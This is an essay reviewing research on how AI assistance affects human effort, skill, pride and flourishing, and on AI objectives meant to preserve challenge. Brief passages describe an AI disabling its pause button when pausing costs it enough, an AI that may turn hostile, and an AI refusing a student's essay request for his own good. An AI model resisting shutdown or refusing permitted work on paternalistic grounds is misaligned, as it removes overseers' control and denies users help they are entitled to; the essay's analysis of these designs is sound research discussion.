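How much people value doing things without help is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have studied a simple version of it for decades. They offer people a choice between an easier and a harder task, and most pick the easier one. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* cites experiments in which participants avoided the more demanding option even when both took the same time and led to the same number of errors. In another experiment, people accepted physical pain to avoid mental work.

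Plenty of people spend Sunday afternoon on a hard crossword. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* notes that nobody pays them for it, and the reward may be the feeling of being good at something. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called this the "effort paradox" in a 2018 review. People treat effort as something to avoid, but they also value things more when they have worked for them, and sometimes they seem to want the effort itself.

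In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had some participants assemble a plain cardboard storage box and showed others an identical box, already assembled. The builders bid 78 cents on average to keep theirs, and the others bid 48 cents. In further experiments, the effect disappeared when people didn't finish what they were making or had to take it apart. This fits Bradford's view that an achievement needs a product, although assembling a box is a much smaller project than two years of work on a boat.

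It is less clear that building made the builders better off. Someone who has already put in the work has a motive to think the result was worth it. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* gives some support to this explanation. Its participants valued a reward more after working for it if the reward was their own. When they worked for somebody else's reward, effort lowered its value to them before, during and after the task. This is a little awkward for Lederman's view that serving others makes a life go better, but the result might change if the other person were a friend or relative.

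A minority of people choose the harder task. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* describes a number-sorting experiment in which a quarter of participants made the effort even when it earned them no extra money. Some said they found the sorting interesting, and others didn't want to sit idle or get out of practice. They may also have wanted to impress the experimenter. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found a strong overall preference for the easy task, though some people sometimes picked the hard one, mostly when it might pay more. How often they did so depended on how much the harder task slowed them down, so what looks like a taste for difficulty may partly be ability.

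Sorting numbers isn't anyone's lifelong goal, so these experiments provide little evidence about process goals. They do suggest that if an easy way is always available, people will often take it without much thought.

### Flow, competence and new powers

Flow is the state of being so absorbed in an activity that a person loses track of time and of herself. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described it to explain why people do demanding things for no outside reward. In his original model, flow occurs when a person's skills match the challenge. According to *A Scoping Review of Flow Research*, later versions also required both to be high. If that is right, an AI that removed challenge would also remove flow.

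The evidence for matching difficulty to skill is mixed. *Flow Experiences During Visuomotor Skill Acquisition* followed people as they learned a fast steering game that continually adjusted to their ability. They reported an average flow of 5.1 out of 7, which did not rise as they improved. This fits the theory, but nobody played a version that was too easy or too hard, so the adjustment may not have been the cause. *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* reports a stricter test, with predictions registered in advance. About 300 people played a tactical game against an AI opponent that secretly controlled the game's difficulty. The balance between difficulty and skill made no significant difference to their enjoyment or engagement.

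*A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* replaces the balance with a quantity that readers of the empowerment literature will recognise. It proposes that flow depends on the mutual information between what a person does and whether she gets the result she wants, and it supports this with five experiments on simple games. Suppose the climber reaches the summit whenever she gets one difficult move right, and never otherwise. The mutual information is then just the uncertainty about whether she will get it right:

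| How often she gets the move right | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 3 times in 10 | 0.88 bits |
| 5 times in 10 | 1 bit |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.47 bits |
| Always | 0 bits |

Effective empowerment is also zero if the AI carries the climber up whatever she does. Channel capacity, by contrast, is highest when she never fails. Effective empowerment is closer to the theory of flow because it depends on what she actually does. An AI that made her infallible would therefore give her the most power, as measured by channel capacity, but the least flow. If the theory holds outside the laboratory, it explains rather well why people tire of games they always win.

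Other research gives more support to Cannell's view that fun is largely about gaining power. Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which people combine four starting elements to make up to 720 objects. The players preferred to make objects that looked likely to combine with many others, even though the game did not reward them for it. When the researchers removed the recognisable names, so that players could not guess which objects would be useful, this preference vanished. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* cites this result, along with work by Melnikoff and colleagues that connects empowerment with flow, as evidence that adults try to maximise empowerment. But the game lasts only as long as there are objects left to discover, so a program that gave players all 720 would spoil it.

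Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory lists competence, autonomy and close relations with other people as three basic psychological needs. Competence means feeling effective in what one does. According to the theory, people enjoy an activity for its own sake when it meets these needs. The theory doesn't imply a single prediction about AI, because help with a hard problem may make a student feel more capable or may make her feel that she isn't the one solving it.

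### Skill once the help has gone

AI help can change what a person is able to do alone, how much she enjoys doing it, and how well her life goes as a whole. A student can enjoy lessons that teach her nothing, and a programmer can lose a skill she never cared about without her life getting worse. Almost all the experiments measure skill or enjoyment over minutes or weeks.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of AI use in school mathematics. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classrooms in a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some practised with their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Compared with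 pupils who had no AI, those with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more practice problems and those with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more. When the pupils then worked alone, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. Those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as pupils who had never had AI, despite their gains in practice.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues asked whether people also give up sooner. They ran three randomised online trials with 1,222 American adults. One group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had been given the answers, so participants could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The control group worked without AI throughout. Everyone could skip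 problems, and nobody lost money for skipping or for a wrong answer.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with an AI could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. They excluded 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, which favoured the controls. In the second trial, they screened people before anyone had help, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant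 in that trial (*p* = 0.24), but it was in the reading trial, where the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

How people used the AI seemed to matter more. In the second trial, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the controls, and the 37 people who had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent. These groups had scored about equally on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it probably cared more about fractions than most people do.

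Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so ordinary work begins to feel slow. People who never struggle also don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the trials lasted only about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. Some of the skipping may have come from irritation at losing a helper, which might have worn off within hours.

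Adults learning something for their job may have more reason to persist than paid volunteers doing fractions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without help. Anthropic, where the research took place, gives average scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the others. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 per cent. The largest difference was in finding errors in code. The AI group had met fewer errors while working, so they had less practice at fixing them.

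They were not significantly faster either, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked it a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
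| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and again nobody assigned people to them. But the two people with the highest score had let the AI write the code, just as the four in the top row had. Unlike those four, they then went back and worked out why it ran. The mathematician in the earlier example comes to understand a finished proof in much the same way, by studying it.

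In the first pilot study for this experiment, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After clearer warnings, about 25 per cent still did. They were working for pay and had no particular wish to learn the library, so they aren't like Clara, who wants to write her own novel. Still, people evidently often ignore a request to work without AI when it is easily available.

Two other experiments had similar results. *Borrowed or kept?* reports that people who adopted an AI's answers directly reasoned less well on their own 15 to 20 minutes later than people who had never used it. This was not true of people who produced their own answers first. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Here too, the gap may simply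 be because weaker solvers asked for help more often.

Help doesn't always reduce learning, because someone who is completely stuck learns very little without it. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) describes an experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, half of whom could have an AI write code for them. The half with AI finished more, made fewer errors, and did just as well as the others once the AI was gone. A week later they were slightly ahead, though not significantly. But after each task, every child had to modify the code by hand, which meant understanding it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared worked solutions with no help among 274 people. Scores rose by 17 per cent with ChatGPT's solutions and by 1.85 per cent without help.

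People generally seem to learn a skill when they still have to do the thinking it consists of, and an AI can either leave that thinking to them or do it for them. Losing the skill hardly matters to an AI that maximises empowerment and expects always to be available, as the climber's figures showed. Perfectionists would still count it as a loss, unless people went on to develop something better.

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI now allows them to do. About 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9 per cent described doing work that had been beyond them before, which is the higher level of struggle that Karlan hopes for. But the developers were judging their own progress, and people who can produce something new with an AI may overestimate how much of it they could do on their own.

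### Motivation and pride

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily make people unhappy. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study enjoyed the work with or without an AI, although those without one felt they had learned more. A hedonist could conclude from those answers that the AI did no harm.

*AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, an article in Fortune (Braun, 2025), describes four experiments by Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) in which 3,500 people wrote Facebook posts, emails and performance reviews. Some wrote the first piece with ChatGPT and the second alone, while the rest wrote both alone. After using ChatGPT, people reported an 11 per cent fall in intrinsic motivation, which is interest in a task for its own sake, and a 20 per cent rise in boredom. The researchers think people felt less in charge of what they produced, and so less attached to it.

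A simpler explanation is contrast. Writing a performance review by hand is bound to seem more tedious right after watching a machine write one. That would still matter to anyone who wants to do some things the hard way, because the easy way would have made the hard way a little less enjoyable. But the study measured how people felt about a second dull task on the same occasion, which doesn't show that they would lose interest in something they loved.

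In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) studied story writing, a task that people sometimes love. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT the next, dividing the work in one of three ways. One group let the AI invent, outline, draft and edit the story, and could only approve or reject what it wrote. Another group invented and outlined the story and left the prose to the AI. The third group worked alongside the AI throughout.

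Students who could only approve felt worst about it. Their rating of how much the process let them do what they wanted fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7, and in essays written afterwards they expressed less pride in their stories than the others. One student felt "super removed" from the story. Their stories also got lower marks for overall quality than those of students who had worked alongside the AI, which may be why some of them were less proud. Students who had only planned the story were about as proud as those who had worked on every stage.

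This is good news for people who want to have made something but don't enjoy every part of making it. It suggests that Clara could hand over a lot of typing and still feel that the novel was hers, as long as she decided what happened in it. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model. A language model identified the expressions of pride in the essays, and a person checked a fifth of them. The approving students had also been forbidden to contribute ideas, which few people would accept for long. The programmers in the empowerment study described earlier, who preferred an assistant that wrote less, may have felt something similar.

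Studies of students often find that AI improves motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, reports gains among students learning programming and foreign languages, and *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites experiments in which students became more motivated when their teaching included AI. The usual explanation draws on the concept of competence in self-determination theory. Immediate feedback makes a course feel manageable, and students who feel they can succeed want to continue.

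This doesn't contradict the findings of Wu and colleagues. A language course is hard enough to make many people give up, and help can keep them going. People can finish an email to a colleague without help, so using AI for it removes the only interesting part. The studies also measured motivation at different times, since students usually report theirs while they still have the AI. Novelty may also explain some of their enthusiasm. There is little evidence about long-term effects. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* surveyed employees at two points in time and linked AI use to later burnout through intrinsic motivation, but it couldn't rule out that jobs that use more AI are worse in other ways.

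### Deferring to an AI in private life

The study most relevant to flourishing, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at what people ask an AI to decide for them. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, and the paper gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting a satellite navigation device.

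This is quite different from empowerment in Heitzig and Potham's sense, which measures what a person could bring about. If a man has the AI write every message to a woman he hopes to marry, and the messages are charming, his chance of marrying her goes up, and so does his power in their sense. By the other definition, he may be losing power if the man she comes to know isn't him. Sharma and colleagues found users in roughly this position, who asked for word-for-word scripts over 50 or 100 exchanges and apparently sent them unchanged. Some regretted it afterwards, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and realized only then that they had wanted to say something themselves.

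Such cases are rare. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential was most common for beliefs, where it appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent on health, and less than 1 per cent on software. Only 0.018 per cent of all conversations showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot.

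Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so an AI that learned from people's immediate reactions would learn to have more of them. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may simply like to defer sometimes, and a life-satisfaction theorist might accept that explanation. The study has no comparison with people who took their troubles to a friend, a priest or a magazine column, and such advisers may be just as bossy. It also has no data on what happened to users after a conversation ended, so it shows where an AI could make lives worse but not how often it does.

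### Chess, Go and mathematics

People have kept playing chess even though machines are better at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Chess.com still announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* contributed a lot to the growth, but chess's continued popularity suggests that the existence of a better player doesn't make a game pointless.

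It helps that players hardly ever have to play against a computer. The site pairs people of similar strength and closes the accounts of those who cheat by using a program, a shared rule like the one that kept horses out of Greek footraces. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years, has never much liked playing computers, and once compared it to losing to an opponent who is very stupid and beats you anyway. But he has credited AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, with changing his style.

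Computers have also had unwelcome effects on chess. Professionals now use them to prepare their openings, sometimes for twenty moves or more, and in 2019 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik complained that players could get through whole games on preparation alone. He worked with the makers of AlphaZero to test altered rules, such as a ban on castling. Other top players have taken up a form of the game that shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes most memorised openings useless. Both changes were meant to make players think at the board again rather than remember what a program had found.

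Machines overtook Go players suddenly, in 2016, so the effect on the players' skill is easier to see. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had barely changed for decades, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before. Some of this was surely copying, but the new moves continued to work well in positions where copying wouldn't help.

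Go players reacted differently to AlphaGo. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost to it in private in 2015, helped test it, and said it had made him a better player. Lee Sedol told the New York Times in 2024 that losing to it had felt like the collapse of his world, and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had grown up seeing Go as an art that two people create together, and he found little of that in a program that produced the right answer at once. Karlan may be right that Lee's achievements kept their value, but at 36 Lee stopped wanting to add to them. Many of his rivals trained with the new programs and kept playing.

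We can't learn much from either game about work that other people need. No one else needs a chess player's wins, so machines that can also win don't take away the reason to play. But people do want theorems proved, and AI systems have begun to produce research-level proofs.

A single mathematician once had a similar effect on a small scale. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston recalls that as a young man he proved so much, so quickly, about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) that other people left the subject. They advised students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Everyone was still free to work on foliations, and Thurston thought plenty of good questions were left, but people no longer expected to do work that mattered before he got there.

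Thurston came to blame the way he had written up his results. He had published proofs that experts could check, but had done little to pass on the way of thinking behind them. He decided that most mathematicians want understanding more than a stock of answers, and took the long dispute over the four-colour theorem as a sign of this. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the theorem in 1976 by using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could read, and many people remained dissatisfied although few doubted the result. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, Thurston held back some proofs and spent years explaining the ideas to others, and this time the field grew.

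An AI that explained its proofs well might have the same effect, and give more people than ever the pleasure of understanding mathematics. But the people who gathered around Thurston were also proving things he hadn't. Those who left foliations could move to subjects he hadn't had time to work on. They wouldn't have that option with a system that could work on every subject at once.

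## Objectives and designs meant to preserve challenge

How much such a system leaves for people to do depends partly on the objective its designers give it. Several researchers have proposed objectives that would leave more of the effort to people, and an invented example helps to compare them. On Wednesday evening, a student asks an AI to write his history essay, which is due on Friday. If he wrote it himself, he would have a 0.6 chance of producing a good one. An empowerment maximiser that counts only end-state goals writes it for him at once, because this raises his chance of having a good essay from 0.6 to 1.

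### An AI that expects to break down

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it might stop working. The designers wrap the AI's world model, which predicts the results of its actions, in a second model. This second model adds a probability δ at every step that the AI becomes defunct, temporarily or permanently, and does nothing. In those futures, people can't do anything that requires the AI's help, so the AI has a reason to give weight to what they can do alone.

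Suppose the AI counts just two goals, handing in a good essay and handing in nothing. While it is working, the student is certain of both, so his own skill adds nothing to his power. If the AI writes all his essays, his success rate alone drops to three in ten. If it refuses for a year, he practises and reaches nine in ten. With the settings used earlier for the climber, the AI tries to keep the sum of 1/Σ*C*² over the years as low as possible:

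- a year with the AI's help adds 0.50;
- the year of refusal adds 0.74;
- a year after a breakdown adds 0.92 if his skill has decayed and 0.55 if he has practised.

Refusing therefore costs 0.24, and practice saves about 0.36 in each year without the AI. If a breakdown is permanent, the result over the next 40 years depends on δ:

| Assumed chance of breakdown per year | Expected years without the AI | Saved by practising | Cost of refusing |
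|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 2.64 | 0.24 |

The AI writes the essay in the top row and refuses in the other two. These figures leave out discounting, which makes distant breakdowns matter less. Presumably for this reason, Heitzig and Potham require δ to exceed 1 − γ, where γ is the AI's own discount factor. If each year counts for one per cent less than the year before, the assumed chance of breakdown must be above one per cent a year.

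They also describe an AI that assumes it may turn permanently hostile. The designers reverse the sign of people's power in the hostile states, so the AI predicts that its later self will try to make people as powerless as possible. A second reversal, at the moment the AI turns hostile, ensures that the present AI still counts people's power as good. This design would favour skills that don't require the student to trust the AI, such as checking a date in a library, because a hostile AI could give him false ones.

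Human skill may also make an AI easier to switch off, because an AI that people could manage without would have less reason to resist a pause. In one of Heitzig and Potham's small models, a person has *d* more bits of power while the AI is running than while it is paused, and pauses it with probability *p* at each step. If the person is powerful either way, the AI leaves the pause button working only if *p* × γ × *d* is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, it disables the button once *p* is above about one in ten if *d* is 10 bits, or about one in two if *d* is 2 bits.

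An AI that assumes it may fail could still protect the student without any effort on his part, by building a spare AI. If the spare always worked, his skill would again be worth nothing, so the designers would have to make the AI assume that all such machines could fail together. They would also have to accept the other effects of a pessimistic δ. For example, an AI that overestimates its chance of breaking down may withhold a medical treatment that only it can provide.

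Even when it works as intended, this design values difficulty only for the ability it builds and maintains. Once the student can write well, the design gives the AI a reason to keep him in practice, but no other reason to leave his essays to him. Bradford would say the student loses an achievement each time the AI writes an essay for him, and the calculation leaves out that loss.

### Empowerment as a limit, or as half of the objective

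Heitzig and Potham mention another possibility, which is to give the AI some other job and use human power only to limit how it does that job. The job might be to work out what its user wants and help with it. An action in state *s* is then permissible if

E[−2^(−*L*(*s*′))] ≥ −2^(−η*P*(*s*)) / (1 − γ),

where *s*′ is the state that follows, *P* is people's combined power now and *L* is their long-term power. The right-hand side is the score for keeping everyone's power at today's level forever. The AI may do what the user asks as long as it doesn't expect to fall below that score.

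For the student, suppose the AI counts three goals: handing in nothing, handing in an essay by the AI, and handing in a good essay of his own. He can always achieve the first two, and working alone he achieves the third with probability 0.6, so his power is log₂ (1 + 1 + 0.6²) = 1.24 bits. The AI can write a single essay for him because that will hardly affect his skill. If he asks it to write every essay until he graduates, his success rate when working alone falls to 0.3 and his power to 1.06 bits, so the AI has to refuse unless it can make up for the loss. It never has to teach him anything, which may suit people who want an assistant that does them no harm but doesn't try to improve them.

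But the AI could make up the difference too easily. One new thing that the student can do slightly more than half the time, such as making a short film, adds as much to the sum of squares as the decline in his writing takes away. The limit also moves, because if he loses some skill for a reason the AI didn't foresee, his lower power becomes the level that it has to maintain. The designers could instead require the AI to maintain the power people had at the outset, but Heitzig and Potham warn that such a rule may become impossible to satisfy. If the student had a serious accident, for instance, perhaps no available action would restore what he could do before.

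Cannell proposes a mixture in which the AI learns people's short-term values and uses empowerment for the long term. The student wants a free evening, so his short-term values favour having the AI write the essay. Empowerment counts against this only if being able to write will still give him power in a world full of AI systems that write. If it will, somebody has to decide how to weigh his free evening against a slight improvement in his writing.

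Heitzig and Potham suggest a smoother mixture, in which the AI first gives every possible goal the same weight and then shifts weight towards the goals the person seems to have. Suppose it starts with a weight of one half each on "has a good essay" and "wrote a good essay himself". Raising the student's own success rate from 0.6 to 0.9 then adds 0.5 × (0.81 − 0.36) = 0.225 to the sum. After a term of asking only for finished essays, the weight on writing them himself might be 0.05, and the same improvement would add about 0.02. The AI would have inferred from his requests that he doesn't care about writing, when he may only have been tired. Heitzig and Potham also give the AI a rate of *unlearning*. If the weights drifted back towards equality over the summer, teaching him in September would again add more to the sum.

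### Difficulty as something to learn

A commenter on *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* proposed that a very capable AI should approach the world as a game developer would. It would predict people's goals, and how difficult each person wants them to be, from what they say and choose. It would then let people achieve any goal they could think of, with the amount of effort that would make the accomplishment satisfying. Another commenter preferred a "soft cap", an AI that improves life significantly but stops short of maximum happiness. People would do the rest with their own brains, mostly on tasks like those their ancestors faced. The soft cap would leave something to do even for people who would rather not, whereas the AI in the first proposal would try to suit each person.

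If the student would be proud of an essay that took him five hours but would give up after eight, the AI might supply the reading list and a rough outline and leave the rest to him. To do this, it has to know both figures. Suppose he said in September that he wanted to write every essay himself, then asked for a finished essay nine times out of ten, and in July is glad to have written six out of ten. His plans, choices and hindsight conflict, and there are reasons to distrust each. Making a resolution in September takes no effort. People often take the easy way without much thought. And people tend to value whatever they have worked on, even a cardboard box, so he might have been glad of almost any amount of effort.

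His rating of each answer as he receives it would be even worse evidence, because users gave favorable ratings to the disempowering conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

The AI would probably learn more from an experiment. With the student's permission, it could decide at random whether to give him hints or a full draft, and ask him a month later which he would like next time. He would then be comparing two things he had tried. The AI could also learn from choices he made in advance, particularly if he kept to them when he was free to cancel. Neither method would work well for something a person does only once, like writing a first novel or bringing up a first child.

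The comparison with games has limits too. A game developer can let every player win, but two students who want the same essay prize can't both win it, however hard they work. A player also knows that somebody designed the game, while the student might not know that the AI chose his essay question because he could just about manage it. If he found out, he might feel that the test had been rigged in his favour. The commenter wanted a world that "still feels like we've fought for our achievements". That feeling would be enough for a hedonist, but anyone who agrees with Nozick would also want the fight to be real.

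### Making flourishing the target

Other researchers want AI developers to aim at flourishing directly. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) compares current work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which became good at describing illness but had no account of a good life. The group, which includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems that remain safe and also support flourishing, in ways that users and communities help to define. They say that flourishing lives may include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes even suffering. They also warn that training a system to maximise a single stand-in for well-being, such as happiness or productivity, could distort the well-being it was supposed to serve.

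Laukkonen and colleagues offer a research programme rather than a finished measure, but one measure they discuss, *scaffolded success*, fits the student well. An AI succeeds in this sense if it helps a person complete a task while also building the skills the person needs to do it alone later, or to supervise it at an expert level. A finished essay on Wednesday night would count as half a success at most. To show whether the student had also built those skills, somebody would have to test the student's next essay without the AI, much as the researchers tested the Turkish pupils. For quicker results, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest tracking whether people feel more autonomous, more competent and closer to others, the three needs in self-determination theory.

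Scaffolded success allows for difficulty only while a person is learning. A student who had learned to write, or to direct an AI that writes, would get no credit for struggling further. Laukkonen and colleagues' idea of flourishing is broader than this measure, because they include significant accomplishments among the goods that objective-list theorists recognise.

The gap between the idea and the measure is wider in *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026). The paper uses a questionnaire with two questions on each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Achievement isn't among them, although the paper mentions that the psychologist Martin Seligman's model of well-being includes it. The student could therefore have the AI write every essay for three years without directly lowering any of the six scores.

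In their text, however, VanderWeele and Teubner sound like perfectionists. They argue that people who outsource reasoning or creativity give up part of a good life, because using these capacities is itself part of flourishing. They say a person who tries and fails to write a poem may gain patience, fortitude and skill, even if an AI would have written a better one. They expect students who routinely generate essays with AI to end up writing less well. They also suggest that institutions could require people to show they have mastered a task before using AI for it, so that they can judge what it produces.

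Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, turn flourishing into a formula. They define six dimensions, which are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. *F* is a weighted sum of these, and an AI would maximise

*R* = α*Π* + β*F*,

where *Π* is profit, output or whatever the system pursues now, and α and β are weights. As machines make goods abundant, Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1. There is again no dimension for achievement or challenge. Resilience appears under emotional well-being and purpose under spiritual well-being, so challenge counts only as far as it affects these.

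They also propose a *return on flourishing*, the change in *F* per unit of "invested resources, capital, or effort". This creates a problem for anyone who values difficulty, because effort lowers the return by definition and counts as a benefit only if it improves at least one of the six dimensions. Suppose the student needs one hour to get an essay from the AI and check it, and ten hours to write one. If both essays raise *F* by the same amount, the AI's has ten times the return. Writing it himself has the higher return only if it raises *F* more than ten times as much.

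Ruan and colleagues set limits on maximising this ratio. They would approve an AI project only if no dimension fell below an agreed threshold, no affected group suffered an unacceptable loss, and no feasible alternative did better. They imagine a company where AI raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, but staff find their work less meaningful and feel less autonomous. The company would have to redesign the project. A loss of challenge could also stop a project, provided that people noticed it and minded. If staff were pleased to have less to do, the safeguards would not prevent the loss. Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

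The Flourishing AI Benchmark, from 2025, rates models' answers on seven dimensions, including character, meaning, relationships and faith. According to Ruan and colleagues, it combines the scores with a geometric mean so that strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. The protection is modest, since a model with 90 points on six dimensions and 30 on the seventh would still score 77, compared with an ordinary average of 81. The first evaluation covered 28 models and found them weakest on faith, character and meaning. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that current evaluations of this kind mostly use a single question and mark a single answer. A model could therefore score well for advising a student on the value of hard work, even if it would write the student's essay in the next conversation.

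### What developers do now

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude as relying more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should provide the code. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. The student has said nothing about improving, so his case depends on what Claude infers from the request.

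OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on who gives the instruction. It ranks OpenAI's rules above those of developers who build products on its models, and developers' rules above users' requests. In an example from the first version, published in May 2024, a developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor and guide students without giving them the answer. A student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. In the response that OpenAI prefers, the tutor keeps guiding. The student still has to work through the problem because the developer wanted that, and the model doesn't have to judge what is good for the student. If the student opens an ordinary chatbot that has no such instruction, this part of the Model Spec doesn't stop it from doing the work for him.

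Study modes offer the same arrangement to individuals. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google have similar features. The model is instructed to find out what the student already knows, ask guiding questions, give hints and check that he has understood. This resembles the GPT Tutor that did no measurable harm in the Turkish trial, but in that trial the researchers decided which pupils got it. A student using ChatGPT can turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation, and may do so when he is tired and wants to finish his work.

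Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) tested how assistants behave without such a mode. Their HumanAgencyBench covers six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. Language models wrote the test requests and marked the replies. Support for human agency was low to moderate overall and differed widely between developers, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding the manipulation of users' values. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Still, unlike the flourishing questionnaires, the benchmark rewards an assistant for leaving some of the thinking to the user.

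### The charge of paternalism

If an AI refuses to write a student's essay because writing it himself would be good for him, it is being paternalistic, since it interferes with his choice for his own sake and without his consent. It also has to judge what is good for him, and supporters of empowerment wanted an AI that would not need to make that judgement.

Under the empowerment formula, a permanent refusal reduces the student's power even if he practises, just as losing the lift for good would reduce the trained climber's. With the three goals above, the student's empowerment would fall from 1.24 bits to 0.86. He may gain enough from a temporary refusal to make up for the loss, as the climber did from a year without a lift, so the charge can still apply to an empowerment maximiser.

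Schoolwork is a confusing test of paternalism because other people have a stake in it. The teacher set the essay to find out what the student can do, and his classmates are competing with him for marks. An AI that refused to write it to avoid deceiving them would be protecting other people. A clearer test is a retired man who wants an AI to write a family history for his grandchildren, because he deceives nobody if he tells them who wrote it. VanderWeele and Teubner would probably encourage him to try writing it himself, and they address most of this advice to users, who can ignore it. But they also want developers to stop making most or all chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, which would take the choice away from people who like them.

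Declining to help arguably isn't interference when the man can easily ask somebody else. A friend who won't write his family history, for example, hasn't restricted his freedom. This argument is much less convincing if a few companies provide nearly all such help and their models all decline for the same reason.

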